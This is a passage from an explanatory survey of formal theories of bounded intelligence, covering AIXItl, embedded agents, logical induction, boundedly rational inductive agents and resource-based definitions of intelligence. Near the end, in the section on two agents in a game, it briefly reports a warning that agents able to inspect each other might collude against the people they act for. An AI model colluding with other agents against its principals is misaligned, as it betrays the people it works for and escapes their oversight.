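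AIXItl avoids this difficulty by considering only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. Hutter wanted an agent that also takes at most t steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as every other program within these limits, but he notes that such an agent may not exist. He therefore accepted an agent that takes far longer than the programs it considers. Russell and Subramanian could guarantee that a bounded-optimal program exists because it only needs the highest average value and doesn't have to match every other program in every situation.

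Hutter first considered an agent that uses short, fast models of the environment and plans by examining every possible continuation. With enough extra time, this agent would match any agent that plans exhaustively with one such model. But matching such an agent is worth little. An exhaustive chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly, and good chess programs depend on shortcuts. He therefore decided to run complete programs for choosing actions, whatever methods they use, and pick the best output.

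Ideally, the best program would be the one with the highest future reward, as predicted by the mixture ξ if the agent follows that program, but this value is uncomputable. Hutter therefore has each program output an estimate of its own value along with its action. Because a program that always printed a huge estimate would then be chosen every time, he also requires a proof that the program never overstates its value, whatever the history.

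The algorithm has a set-up stage:

1. List every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overstates its value. Keep the programs for which a proof turns up.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. Modify the rest so that a program that has not answered after t steps in a cycle stops, with an estimate of 0 and an arbitrary action.

It then repeats the same steps in every cycle:

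4. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far, reusing their stored work from earlier cycles.
5. Find the program with the highest estimate and take its action.
6. Receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 4.

Suppose four programs fit within the limits on length and time, and their values and estimates in the first cycle are as follows.

| Program | True value | Own estimate | Proof of at most l_P bits |
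|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | No, because the estimate is too high |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | No, because every proof is longer |

Without the proofs, the agent would follow C, the worst of the four. AIXItl follows A. The estimate of 0.5 is a guaranteed minimum for an agent that continues with A, but B and D would both have done better.

A proof can also save computation. A short program that describes an environment may take too long to simulate within t steps, but another program can sometimes use a proof about what the slow one would output. Similarly, one can prove that two methods of calculating π give the same digits without running both.

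### What AIXItl takes and what it misses

Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. If l is 100 bits, 2^l is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a microsecond per program, choosing one action could take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. A hundred bits holds only about 12 characters of text. For programs of one kilobyte, 2^l is about 10²⁴⁶⁶.

Setting up takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, because the algorithm checks every possible proof up to l_P bits long. A proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, setting up takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps. AIXItl sets up only once, but Hutter acknowledges that this would take much longer than all the cycles in any reasonable lifetime.

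This delay does not lower AIXItl's reward, because the environment in Hutter's model waits for each action. The cap of t steps applies to the programs that AIXItl runs but not to AIXItl itself. Its own program can be very short, since it needs only a fixed set of instructions and the three limits. It therefore fits within the length limit once l is large enough, but it exceeds the time limit by a factor of roughly 2^l.

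The theorem about AIXItl is also only about estimates. It states that in every cycle AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof, but a higher estimate doesn't guarantee a higher reward. Suppose the only reward comes at the end of the agent's lifetime, and in the second cycle A's estimate falls to 0.1, although its true value is still 0.6. Another certified program has a correct estimate of 0.3. AIXItl switches to that program and, if it stays with it, gets 0.3 instead of the 0.6 it would have got by continuing with A.

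Hutter discusses several ways in which AIXItl can miss a good program. A program's estimates may be valid but have no proof, or only a proof longer than l_P bits. A program may also act well without being able to justify a high estimate in time. It can still be certified if it outputs an estimate of 0 whenever it cannot verify a higher one, but then AIXItl will hardly ever choose it. Another difficulty is that programs take over from one another in the middle of a task. A chess player who takes over someone else's position may not understand the plan behind it, and Hutter suggests that it is usually better to change players between games.

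Hutter doubts that a program can act well in complicated situations without some process of justification, but he concedes that the justification might not translate into a bound on expected reward. This gap is serious because a neural network trained on examples may choose good actions even though nobody has proved how much reward it will earn across all computable environments. Requiring proofs protects AIXItl from false estimates, but it also favours programs whose value is easy to prove over programs that act well but whose value is hard to prove.

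Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's, in some sense, as the limits l, t and l_P increase. He bases this on a proof that there is a series of programs whose provable estimates approach the best possible value. Each program runs a simple approximation from below for a fixed number of steps and outputs the result, and later programs run it for longer.

Code-breaking illustrates the difference between AIXI and AIXItl. In the RSA system, anyone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number can decrypt messages quickly, but no fast way to find the factors from the number is publicly known. Decryption is easy for AIXI because a short program can describe the whole procedure, including the slow search for the factors. AIXI needs very little information to learn this program, and its running time does not matter. AIXItl could in theory find the factors during its set-up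 and then decrypt messages quickly, but Hutter says that no practical amount of set-up time would be enough.

Hutter remarks that he seems to have transferred the problem of AI "just to a different level," but he counts reducing it to questions about computation as progress. He expects that removing the factor of 2^l without giving up generality will be very difficult, and suggests looking for programs and proofs by cleverer methods than listing them all. Someone would again have to find a good search method.

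### An agent that the environment runs

AIXI and AIXItl both run on a machine outside the environment, so nothing in the environment can slow the machine down, damage it or change its program. Orseau and Ring compare this separation to dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct. They warn that an agent may take serious risks if it does not recognise that outside events can alter its memory or its computer.

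Orseau and Ring begin by combining universal intelligence with bounded optimality. In each cycle, the agent must output an action and the program it will use next, within a limit on time and memory. They note that the definition of the best such agent is uncomputable, although the agent itself is computable. No general procedure can identify the best program, because a program's value depends on a universal mixture of environments.

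Next, Orseau and Ring let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program and memory, while an outside machine still does the agent's computing instantly. No agent can then be the best in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that recognises its code and gives it no reward, but gives every other agent a reward of 1 in each cycle.

Finally, they remove the outside machine. The agent becomes a collection of bits in the environment, and the environment's own rules determine how those bits change. Let h be the series of states the agent has passed through, and hπ′ the same series with a new state π′ at the end. The value of h is then:

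V(h) = Σ ρ(π′ | h) × [γ × u(hπ′) + V(hπ′)], summed over all possible next states π′

Here ρ(π′ | h) is the probability that the environment produces π′ next, u is the utility of the resulting history, and γ is the weight given to that moment. The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations, because both are just changes to the environment. The best agent is the best initial program, π₁:

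π* = argmax V(π₁), over all programs π₁ of at most l bits

Orseau and Ring limit the initial program to l bits, because without a limit the best program might be infinitely long. They interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to use for the initial program. The agent may grow beyond l bits later. Their definition needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent can do.

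Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either live or dead. A cell's state and the states of its eight neighbours determine whether it will be live at the next step. An agent starts as a small square of cells containing a pattern that Orseau and Ring call its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them.

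Suppose a glider will reach the heart in 80 steps. An initial pattern that builds a simple defence in 60 steps saves its heart, while one that takes 100 steps to work out a better defence loses it. The definition therefore disadvantages slow calculation without an explicit limit or penalty on computation. In Legg and Hutter's model, the glider would not move until the agent made its next move.

### Who finds the initial program

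If the agent starts as a square of 10 by 10 cells, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible initial patterns, which is about the number of programs that makes AIXItl impractical. The definition assigns each pattern a value and selects the pattern with the highest, but it gives no procedure for doing so. Simulating every pattern would require knowledge of the surrounding cells and an enormous amount of computation, neither of which comes from the agent's own resources.

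The maximum is therefore taken outside the world that the formula describes. Time in that world starts once the initial program is in place. Like bounded optimality, the formula leaves out the work of finding the program, even if that work used resources that the agent would have needed. Orseau and Ring recognise part of this problem when they write that "genuine choice is exercised only by those processes" that define the initial program, such as programmers, and that the programmers are also part of the environment. But their formula does not include the programmers' work.

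Orseau and Ring also avoid the problem of self-reference by taking the maximum from outside. An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the environment by calculating, so it has to predict the effects of its own prediction. They define the best agent as the initial program with the highest value, whether or not that program reasons about itself.

A designer who wants an agent to reason about itself still faces the problem. According to *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares agree that Orseau and Ring's model fits the real world better than the traditional one. They studied agents that use formal proofs to decide whether to modify themselves, and found two kinds of failure. In the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point, but each day it proves that its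 future self will press it later, so it never does. The other failure, the Löbian obstacle, arises because a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system cannot prove its own reliability. An agent that demands such a proof may reject even an obviously safe successor that reasons the same way.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) calls Orseau and Ring's framework elegant and says its few assumptions allow it to cover any way of embedding an agent. He objects that it gives no way to calculate the probabilities ρ, and concludes that it does not provide a basis for solving the problems of embedded agents. Orseau and Ring had themselves written that "we greatly lack insight into ρ," using ρ to mean the universe we live in.

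They did suggest that ρ could be a universal mixture adjusted for everything people know about the world. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, follows a version of this suggestion by updating a universal distribution on the agent's current state. This gives ρ the numerical values it was criticized for lacking, but they are uncomputable, so the practical objection remains. Leuenberger says finding efficient approximations would require a new direction of research.

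Hibbard proposes that an agent should learn a model of itself from its own history. An agent with limited resources may want to know whether a faster computer would improve its decisions, but it cannot simulate its faster self quickly enough to keep up with the environment. It can instead use its past performance to learn to predict the value of its possible actions. Hibbard gives computable formulas for this, but the agent would have to approximate many of them because exact calculation takes resources that grow exponentially with the length of its history.

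### Agents smaller than their world

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, also consider agents that an environment simulates, and ask what such agents should do with their limited capacity. They note that Orseau and Ring did not consider learning under limited capacity. They focus on continual learning, in which an agent keeps adapting instead of settling on a final policy. Researchers often study this by imposing an artificial limit on an agent's memory or computation. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that such limits can be arbitrary, and that they make it harder to study the effects of giving an agent more capacity.

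In their model, the environment can simulate any algorithm, and each small part of it changes according to the same local rules. The Game of Life meets both conditions. An agent is a finite region of the environment that receives inputs, updates its internal state and produces outputs. Its memory is finite, so it can't produce some patterns of behaviour. For example, an agent with 20 bits of memory has about a million internal states. If its input never changes and its rules are deterministic, it must start repeating itself within about a million steps.

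Lewandowski and colleagues do not ask which initial program best achieves a given goal. They propose a new objective, interactivity, which uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure how much an agent's past helps to predict its future behaviour:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour given the past behaviour as input. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because both terms are small. An agent that tosses a fair coin 1,000 times also scores close to zero, because both terms are about 1,000 bits. A high score requires future behaviour that is complex but predictable from past behaviour.

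However, an agent can score highly on the formula without learning. A device that endlessly repeats a stored list of 1,000 random bits scores about 1,000 bits over its next 1,000 steps, because a short program can copy those bits from its past output. The researchers present the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as a speculative thesis.

Interactivity is also uncomputable in general. For finite agents, one could calculate the necessary complexities by listing every program, but Lewandowski and colleagues point out that this would take more resources than the agent has. They therefore use an approximation that compares the errors of two predictors, one that keeps learning and a copy that stops. They prove that an agent that stops learning does not maximise this quantity. This follows almost directly from the measure, because if neither predictor learns, both make the same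 errors and the score is zero. The proof does not show that agents with other goals must always keep learning.

In their experiments, an agent observed only its own previous actions and tried to keep its interactivity high. Deep networks with a common nonlinear component failed, while deep linear networks succeeded and did better with more layers. The task is useful for comparing learning methods because it needs no external environment or data. It provides little evidence about how the same networks would perform on tasks that people care about.

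### Software and the machine that runs it

Orseau and Ring's initial program does nothing until the environment's rules act on it. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, applies this point to all software and argues that "the concept of intelligent software is flawed." The same string of bits might make one machine press the left button, make another press the right button, and crash a third. Bennett writes a system's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the machine that interprets it, and f₃ is the world in which the system pursues its goals. Because performance depends on f₂(f₁), he considers any claim about f₁ alone subjective.

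He relies on Leike and Hutter's earlier proof that both universal intelligence scores and the claim that AIXI is optimal depend on the choice of reference machine. The objection also applies to AIXItl. Its reference machine determines the weights in the mixture ξ, and the machine that runs the programs determines which of them finish within t steps.

The objection does not apply to every definition that ranks programs. Russell and Subramanian evaluate a program only on a specified machine. In Orseau and Ring's definition, the environment's rules serve as the interpreter, but if ρ is a universal mixture, its weights still depend on the choice of a reference machine. Bennett is right that a program has no behaviour or speed of its own, but people can still compare programs objectively once they agree on a machine and a set of environments.

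Bennett's alternative describes the mind as part of the environment and drops the distinction between software and hardware. He starts with the set of facts that a particular physical system can express, which he calls its vocabulary. Among the policies that give the correct outputs in the examples seen so far, he recommends the "weakest", meaning the one compatible with the largest number of possible statements in that vocabulary. On this view, an explanation should be no more specific than necessary. He claims that this policy is the most likely to succeed on new tasks if all tasks are equally probable.

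This replaces a preference for short programs with an assumption about tasks. Bennett justifies it by saying that any other assumption would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But real systems face some tasks much more often than others, so a designer who knows which tasks are common has reason to use different probabilities.

He also derives an upper bound on intelligent behaviour by choosing the best vocabulary for a task as well as the weakest correct policy. He says nobody can reach this bound in practice, because any system people can build has a finite vocabulary, and too large a vocabulary could make the tasks intractable. His definition does not specify how much computation a system may use to find the weakest policy.

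## Choosing when the consequences follow logically but cannot be computed

Savage's bet on a remote digit of π leaves open what an agent should do if it cannot compute the digit in time. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between 0.6 for certain and a bet that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1, and nothing otherwise. There is no known way to guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps, and at a billion steps a second, 10¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 3 × 10⁸³ years.

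A perfectly rational agent takes the bet if the digit is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0. Over many such choices about different digits, it would average about 0.8. An agent that can find no pattern in the digits should value the bet at 0.5 and take the 0.6 every time. That seems rational, but standard probability theory does not allow the agent to assign the bet that value.

### Logical omniscience

Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A mathematical truth follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of every truth about the digits of π, and of the result of every computation. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

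*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways an agent can be unsure what a known program will output. The agent has empirical uncertainty if it doesn't know the input, perhaps because the input depends on an unseen coin toss. Only observation can remove this uncertainty. The agent has logical uncertainty if it knows the input but hasn't had time to work out the output, and it can reduce this uncertainty just by thinking. Bayes' theorem describes how to learn from observations but doesn't cover learning by thinking.

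A common defence of the laws of probability is that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can do this to anyone who lacks logical knowledge that the bookmaker has. A bookmaker who has worked out that the digit is 0 can sell the bet on π for 0.5 and never lose. This shows that people can lose money through mathematical ignorance, but it does not show that such ignorance is irrational.

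I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker rules of consistency for limited reasoners. He later used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates made in limited time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that these estimates cannot obey the standard axioms. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967), Ian Hacking took up Savage's example and proposed that people need to respect a logical relationship only once they know about it.

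Hacking's rule allows an agent to be unsure of the digit until someone computes it. But it permits a probability of 0.9 as well as 0.5, so it does not imply that the agent should take the 0.6. Other philosophers keep logical omniscience as an ideal that real people fall short of, but that does not help an agent that has to choose now.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for the probabilities an agent assigns to sentences before it has a proof. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent sets a price for every sentence, and a separate process reveals more theorems. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at these prices. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than a polynomial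 in n.

Many sentences are still undecided each day, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares under every way of marking sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems revealed so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all such markings, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A computable series of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

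Suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. The trader never risks more than $5, and after the proof it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, but no proof of either one. A trader that buys ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, pays $5 for shares that must be worth at least $10 once that proof appears. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market that pays out only when a theorem prover proves a sentence. Prices in the simpler market would reflect how likely a sentence is to be provable, whereas logical induction can give sensible probabilities even to sentences that nobody can prove or disprove.

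Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. These prices exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without this condition, a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. It would then have a profitable trade at every price of the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". At 40 cents, for example, the sentence would be true and worth buying, and at 60 cents it would be false and worth selling.

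Among other things, the criterion implies that the price of each sentence converges over time and that the final prices obey the laws of probability. Prices can also become accurate long before a sentence is proved. If an efficient program generates one provable sentence per day, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof appears much later.

For the bet on π, the relevant sentence on day n is "the 2ⁿth binary digit of π is 1". The sentence is quick to write down, but computing the digit takes about 2ⁿ steps. If no efficient rule can pick out days on which the digit is 1 more or less than half the time, the price on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. An agent that relied on these prices would eventually value the bet at 0.5 and take the 0.6 instead.

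The proof shows why "eventually" may mean a very long time. If the price stayed at 45 cents, a trader could gain an average of 5 cents per share by buying. To limit its losses, the trader in the proof never holds more than one undecided share in total. If it buys a share on day 10, the digit becomes known around day 1,024. It can then buy another, but will not learn that result until about day 10³⁰⁸. The price could be wrong for most of that time without giving this trader much profit.

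Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. Its running time depends on the order in which it lists the traders, among other details. They also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, how long its price will take to come within a given distance of $1, because such a program could be used to determine whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible in general. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do, and no usable estimates of how much computation particular tasks need. The algorithm also does not choose which computations to run, so it does not weigh their value against the time they take.

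There are some goals that no program can achieve. For example, we might want an agent to approach certainty in a general statement as it checks more and more cases and finds them all true. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this for every such statement and also become fully consistent in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) continues the study of what computable inductive logics cannot do.

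### Judging hypotheses by their promises

An agent could compare a logical inductor's price for the bet on π with 0.6 and take the better option. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this approach does not work in general, because an agent may also need to estimate what would have happened if it had chosen differently. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a certain 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the 0.5 in this problem and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice in advance. If it were going to take the 0.5, the other option would be worth 1, so it should take that option instead. If it were going to take the other option, that option would be worth 0, so it should take the 0.5. Therefore no deterministic agent can be logically omniscient and also choose the better option here.

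Their theory therefore uses only the rewards an agent actually receives. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, faces an endless series of choices. In each round it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory compares the agent with a set of hypotheses, such as all programs within some limit on running time. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it. The agent must meet two requirements:

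- **No overestimation:** as the number of rounds grows, the average of (estimate − reward) must end up at or below zero.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by taking its recommended option, and the hypothesis's record over those tests must fall without limit.

The record measures how well a hypothesis has kept its promises:

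record = Σ (reward − promise), summed over the tests

Suppose the agent chooses between 0.6 and a new digit of π in each round, and cannot predict the digits.

| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward in tests | Record after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.8 | 0.5 | about −30 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.49 | 0.5 | about +1 |

The hypothesis that predicts 0.6 for the certain payment is always right, so its record never falls. This means the agent can't keep estimating less than 0.6, and because it also can't keep overestimating, it has to earn at least 0.6 on average. Betting on the digit earns only 0.5, so the share of rounds in which the agent doesn't take the 0.6 must shrink to zero. The agent can reject the hypothesis that predicts 0.8, as long as it occasionally tests that hypothesis again.

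If the certain payment were 0.4, the hypothesis promising 0.49 for the bet would matter, because its record rises. The agent would have to earn at least 0.49 on average, and the same argument applies to promises closer to 0.5, so it would have to bet on the digit almost every time.

How demanding the standard is depends on the set of hypotheses. If one hypothesis could compute the digits in time, it could promise 1 when the digit was 1 and 0.6 when it was 0, and always be right. The agent would then have to average 0.8, as a perfectly rational agent would.

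An agent might happen to test a good hypothesis mainly in rounds where every option is poor. Promises allow for this, because a good hypothesis can promise less in those rounds. A simpler rule, which follows whichever hypothesis has led to the most reward in past tests, could wrongly reject the good hypothesis.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives small allowances that add up without limit, so it can eventually afford another test, however much it has lost. The total allowance per round shrinks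 towards zero, which prevents lasting overestimation.

The agent needs slightly more time than the hypotheses it covers. If they run in time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Without this extra time, some hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis. The agent judges a program by its record, whereas AIXItl accepts a program only with a proof about its value.

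One guarantee is that if a fast program can identify an option with at least some known reward in each round, a BRIA will get at least that much on average in the long run. It therefore learns to choose the option with a reward of 0.5 in the problem where the other option's reward depends on the agent's own choice.

A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs only look random. Suppose an option's average payoff is 0.5, and no rule that runs within a given time limit can pick out in advance a series of rounds with a different average. Such a rule might select every second round, or every round after two losses. If the agent runs within the same time limit, it will earn at least 0.5 on average in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same for truly random payoffs. So an agent can learn to treat a digit of π, which is fixed, like a coin toss.

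Researchers who study learning often use a different standard, minimising regret, which is the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward the best option would have given. This can be a poor standard when each option's reward depends on how the agent chooses. Suppose A is worth 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes A, and B is always worth p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A receives 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have given 1, while an agent that always takes B has no regret but receives only 0.25.

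### Two such agents in a game

The same requirements apply when a BRIA's reward depends on another BRIA's move. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, both players get 0.8 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player can guarantee at least 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play in which each gets more than it could guarantee with a fixed move, including permanent cooperation.

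This result is surprising because BRIAs try to maximise only the current reward, whereas players in repeated games can cooperate for the sake of later rounds. In the proof, the two agents use shared randomness to coordinate. They might cooperate in 95% of rounds and estimate a reward of 0.7 throughout. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.7, while the other makes the move that is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 therefore gets only 0.2 in its tests, and its record falls.

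That hypothesis would have achieved what it promised in the ordinary rounds, but the agents never test it in those rounds. The theorem shows that agents can cooperate and still satisfy the criterion, but it doesn't show that agents from different designers would end up cooperating. Agents that almost always defect can satisfy the criterion too.

Other work on cooperation between programs relies on proofs. FairBot, for example, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If a bounded version runs out of time before finding a proof, it has no basis for predicting what its opponent will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as a way for a bounded agent to update its confidence that its opponent will cooperate while it is still searching for a proof. It also warns that agents that can inspect each other might collude against the people they act for.

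### Guarantees without a deadline

The BRIA criterion is defined in terms of choices, estimates, promises and rewards, without reference to the best action, so nobody has to know the digits of π to apply it. A designer can also build a general BRIA, whereas it is usually hard to find a bounded-optimal program. However, Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. An agent that bets on the digit for the first trillion rounds and then follows the auction is still a BRIA. The theory also can't guide someone who faces the choice only once.

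Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. The obstacle is presumably finding the best use, not defining it, because bounded optimality defines it once someone has specified the machine and the environments.

The auction can take a very long time to find a good hypothesis. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the ith hypothesis on the list receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the 0.6, and the tenth can predict the digits. The tenth can't outbid the first until it has saved more than 0.6, which takes about 6 × 10²⁵ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets the conditions and reduces the wait to under 1,000 rounds, but permits more overestimation in the meantime. Even with this larger allowance, the millionth hypothesis would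 wait about 10²³ rounds, and there are more than a million strings of just 20 bits.

The criterion also does not account for how a choice affects later rounds. In Legg and Hutter's playground slide example, a BRIA whose hypotheses included the obvious ones would learn to rest at the bottom for a small reward, because climbing earns nothing in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can help build better practical systems, and whether a stronger criterion could also guarantee the consistent probabilities of a logical inductor. They conjecture that logical inductors could be used to construct BRIAs if the agents made some of their choices pseudorandomly.

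## Definitions that make scarce resources part of intelligence

Oesterheld and colleagues' agents learn to choose well only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. People and machines usually have to act sooner, on whatever they know at the time. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes limited time and knowledge in its definition of intelligence, which is an information-processing system's ability to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources."

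A system has sufficient knowledge, in Wang's sense, if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. It has sufficient resources if it can afford to run that procedure. He places three requirements on an intelligent system:

- it must be finite, with a roughly constant speed and memory that it manages for itself;
- it must work in real time, which means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and every answer loses value with delay;
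- it must be open to any task or information it can read, including tasks beyond its present skills and facts that contradict its beliefs.

Most computer systems fail at least one of these requirements. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book, Wang points out that when a disk is full, the user has to decide how to make space. He also describes a program that needs 3 seconds to solve a problem. It gives the user nothing after 2 seconds, and nothing extra for waiting another 4. Anytime algorithms address this second problem, but Wang considers them a partial solution because they don't address the other requirements.

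### Why ample resources need no intelligence

Solving a problem by ordinary computation requires a precise statement of the problem, an algorithm for it, and enough time and memory to run the algorithm. Wang argues that if all three are available, following the algorithm is enough, and calling the process intelligent adds nothing. Most people would not call a program intelligent for sorting a list. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct, rather than a failure to solve problems.

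Among Simon's house sellers, only the one who has to learn from the offers needs intelligence in Wang's sense, although the informed seller will probably get a better price. Wang accepts such results. He thinks fixed procedures are usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and nothing works in a completely unpredictable one, so intelligence is useful in between, where conditions change but not too quickly.

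Wang uses the same reasoning to defend the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling a problem AI once a computer has solved it. Many researchers complain about this tendency, but he argues that solving a problem takes intelligence only until someone finds a procedure for it, because a computer then only has to run that procedure.

"Insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited". A system with limited resources can refuse every task it cannot handle. Wang says that Simon's bounded rationality would allow this, but his own requirement of openness does not. He also objects to Russell's bounded optimality because it selects one program from a given set. Wang's system, NARS, assembles a new process from small steps for each task and divides its time among tasks by priority. It may answer the same question differently the second time. Wang concludes that NARS does not follow an algorithm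 for solving problems, although each step does. But someone could reproduce its answers by copying the program with its memory and repeating the same inputs with the same timing, so his conclusion is better understood as advice to designers than as a limit on what counts as computation.

Legg and Hutter called Wang's definition, among others, wrong for mentioning limited resources. Wang replies that systems with limited resources have fundamentally different properties from systems with unlimited resources, and that giving a limited system more resources does not necessarily make it more like an unlimited one. He could also have pointed out that his definition does not exclude powerful computers, because resources are insufficient only in relation to the tasks. A very fast machine qualifies if it accepts tasks that exceed its resources.

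A more serious objection is that the definition sets a condition for intelligence but gives no scale for comparing the systems that meet it. If one robot learns its way around a new building in an hour and another takes a month, both can meet the three requirements, and the definition does not measure the difference. Success does not provide a scale either, because Wang judges adaptation by whether the system adjusts to its past experience. A system still counts as adapting if the future turns out differently and its adjustments make matters worse.

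Wang replies that intelligence is "still a matter of degree". One system can be more intelligent than another if it acquires knowledge in more forms, reorganises it in more complicated ways, or adapts more efficiently. He doubts that a fixed set of problems can measure this. He argues that people have similar innate abilities, so a person who solves more IQ test problems is probably a better learner. But a designer can build a computer system that passes the test and can learn nothing else.

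This reply lists ways systems can differ, but it gives no units and no way to compare two systems when each is ahead in a different respect. That is a weakness by Wang's own standards. He judges definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which Chen later borrowed from him: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Under exactness, Wang writes that a definition of something that comes in degrees should help people determine the degree.

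### Dividing achievement by resources

One way to get a scale is to divide what a system achieves by the resources it uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2008 that intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimisation. In his measure, the smaller the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system brought about, the more the system has optimised. A share of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Dividing the bits by the resources used gives the system's efficiency, and "cross-domain" excludes systems that succeed at only one kind of task.

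Ben Goertzel published a more detailed version in 2010 and restated it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). He started from Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which puts no price on computation, and made two changes. He gave goals and environments separate weights, and he divided by resources:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × η(Q) × V(π, μ, g, T) / Q, summed over all μ, g, T and Q

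Here ν(μ) is the weight of the environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal g in that environment. τ(T) is 1 if the period T is a sensible length for judging the goal, and 0 otherwise. V is the expected total reward when the policy π pursues the goal over that period, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources. Goertzel combines time, memory and energy in one number, Q, and calls the resulting measure efficient pragmatic general intelligence.

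Suppose there is only one environment, goal and period. A capable system earns a reward of 0.9 and uses 1,000 units of resources, and a trivial device earns 0.01 and uses 1 unit.

| System | Reward | Resources | Reward per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial device | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Capable system | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.0009 |

The device ranks about 11 times higher. But 1,000 such devices could not replace the capable system, just as 1,000 programs that choose chess moves at random could not replace one good player.

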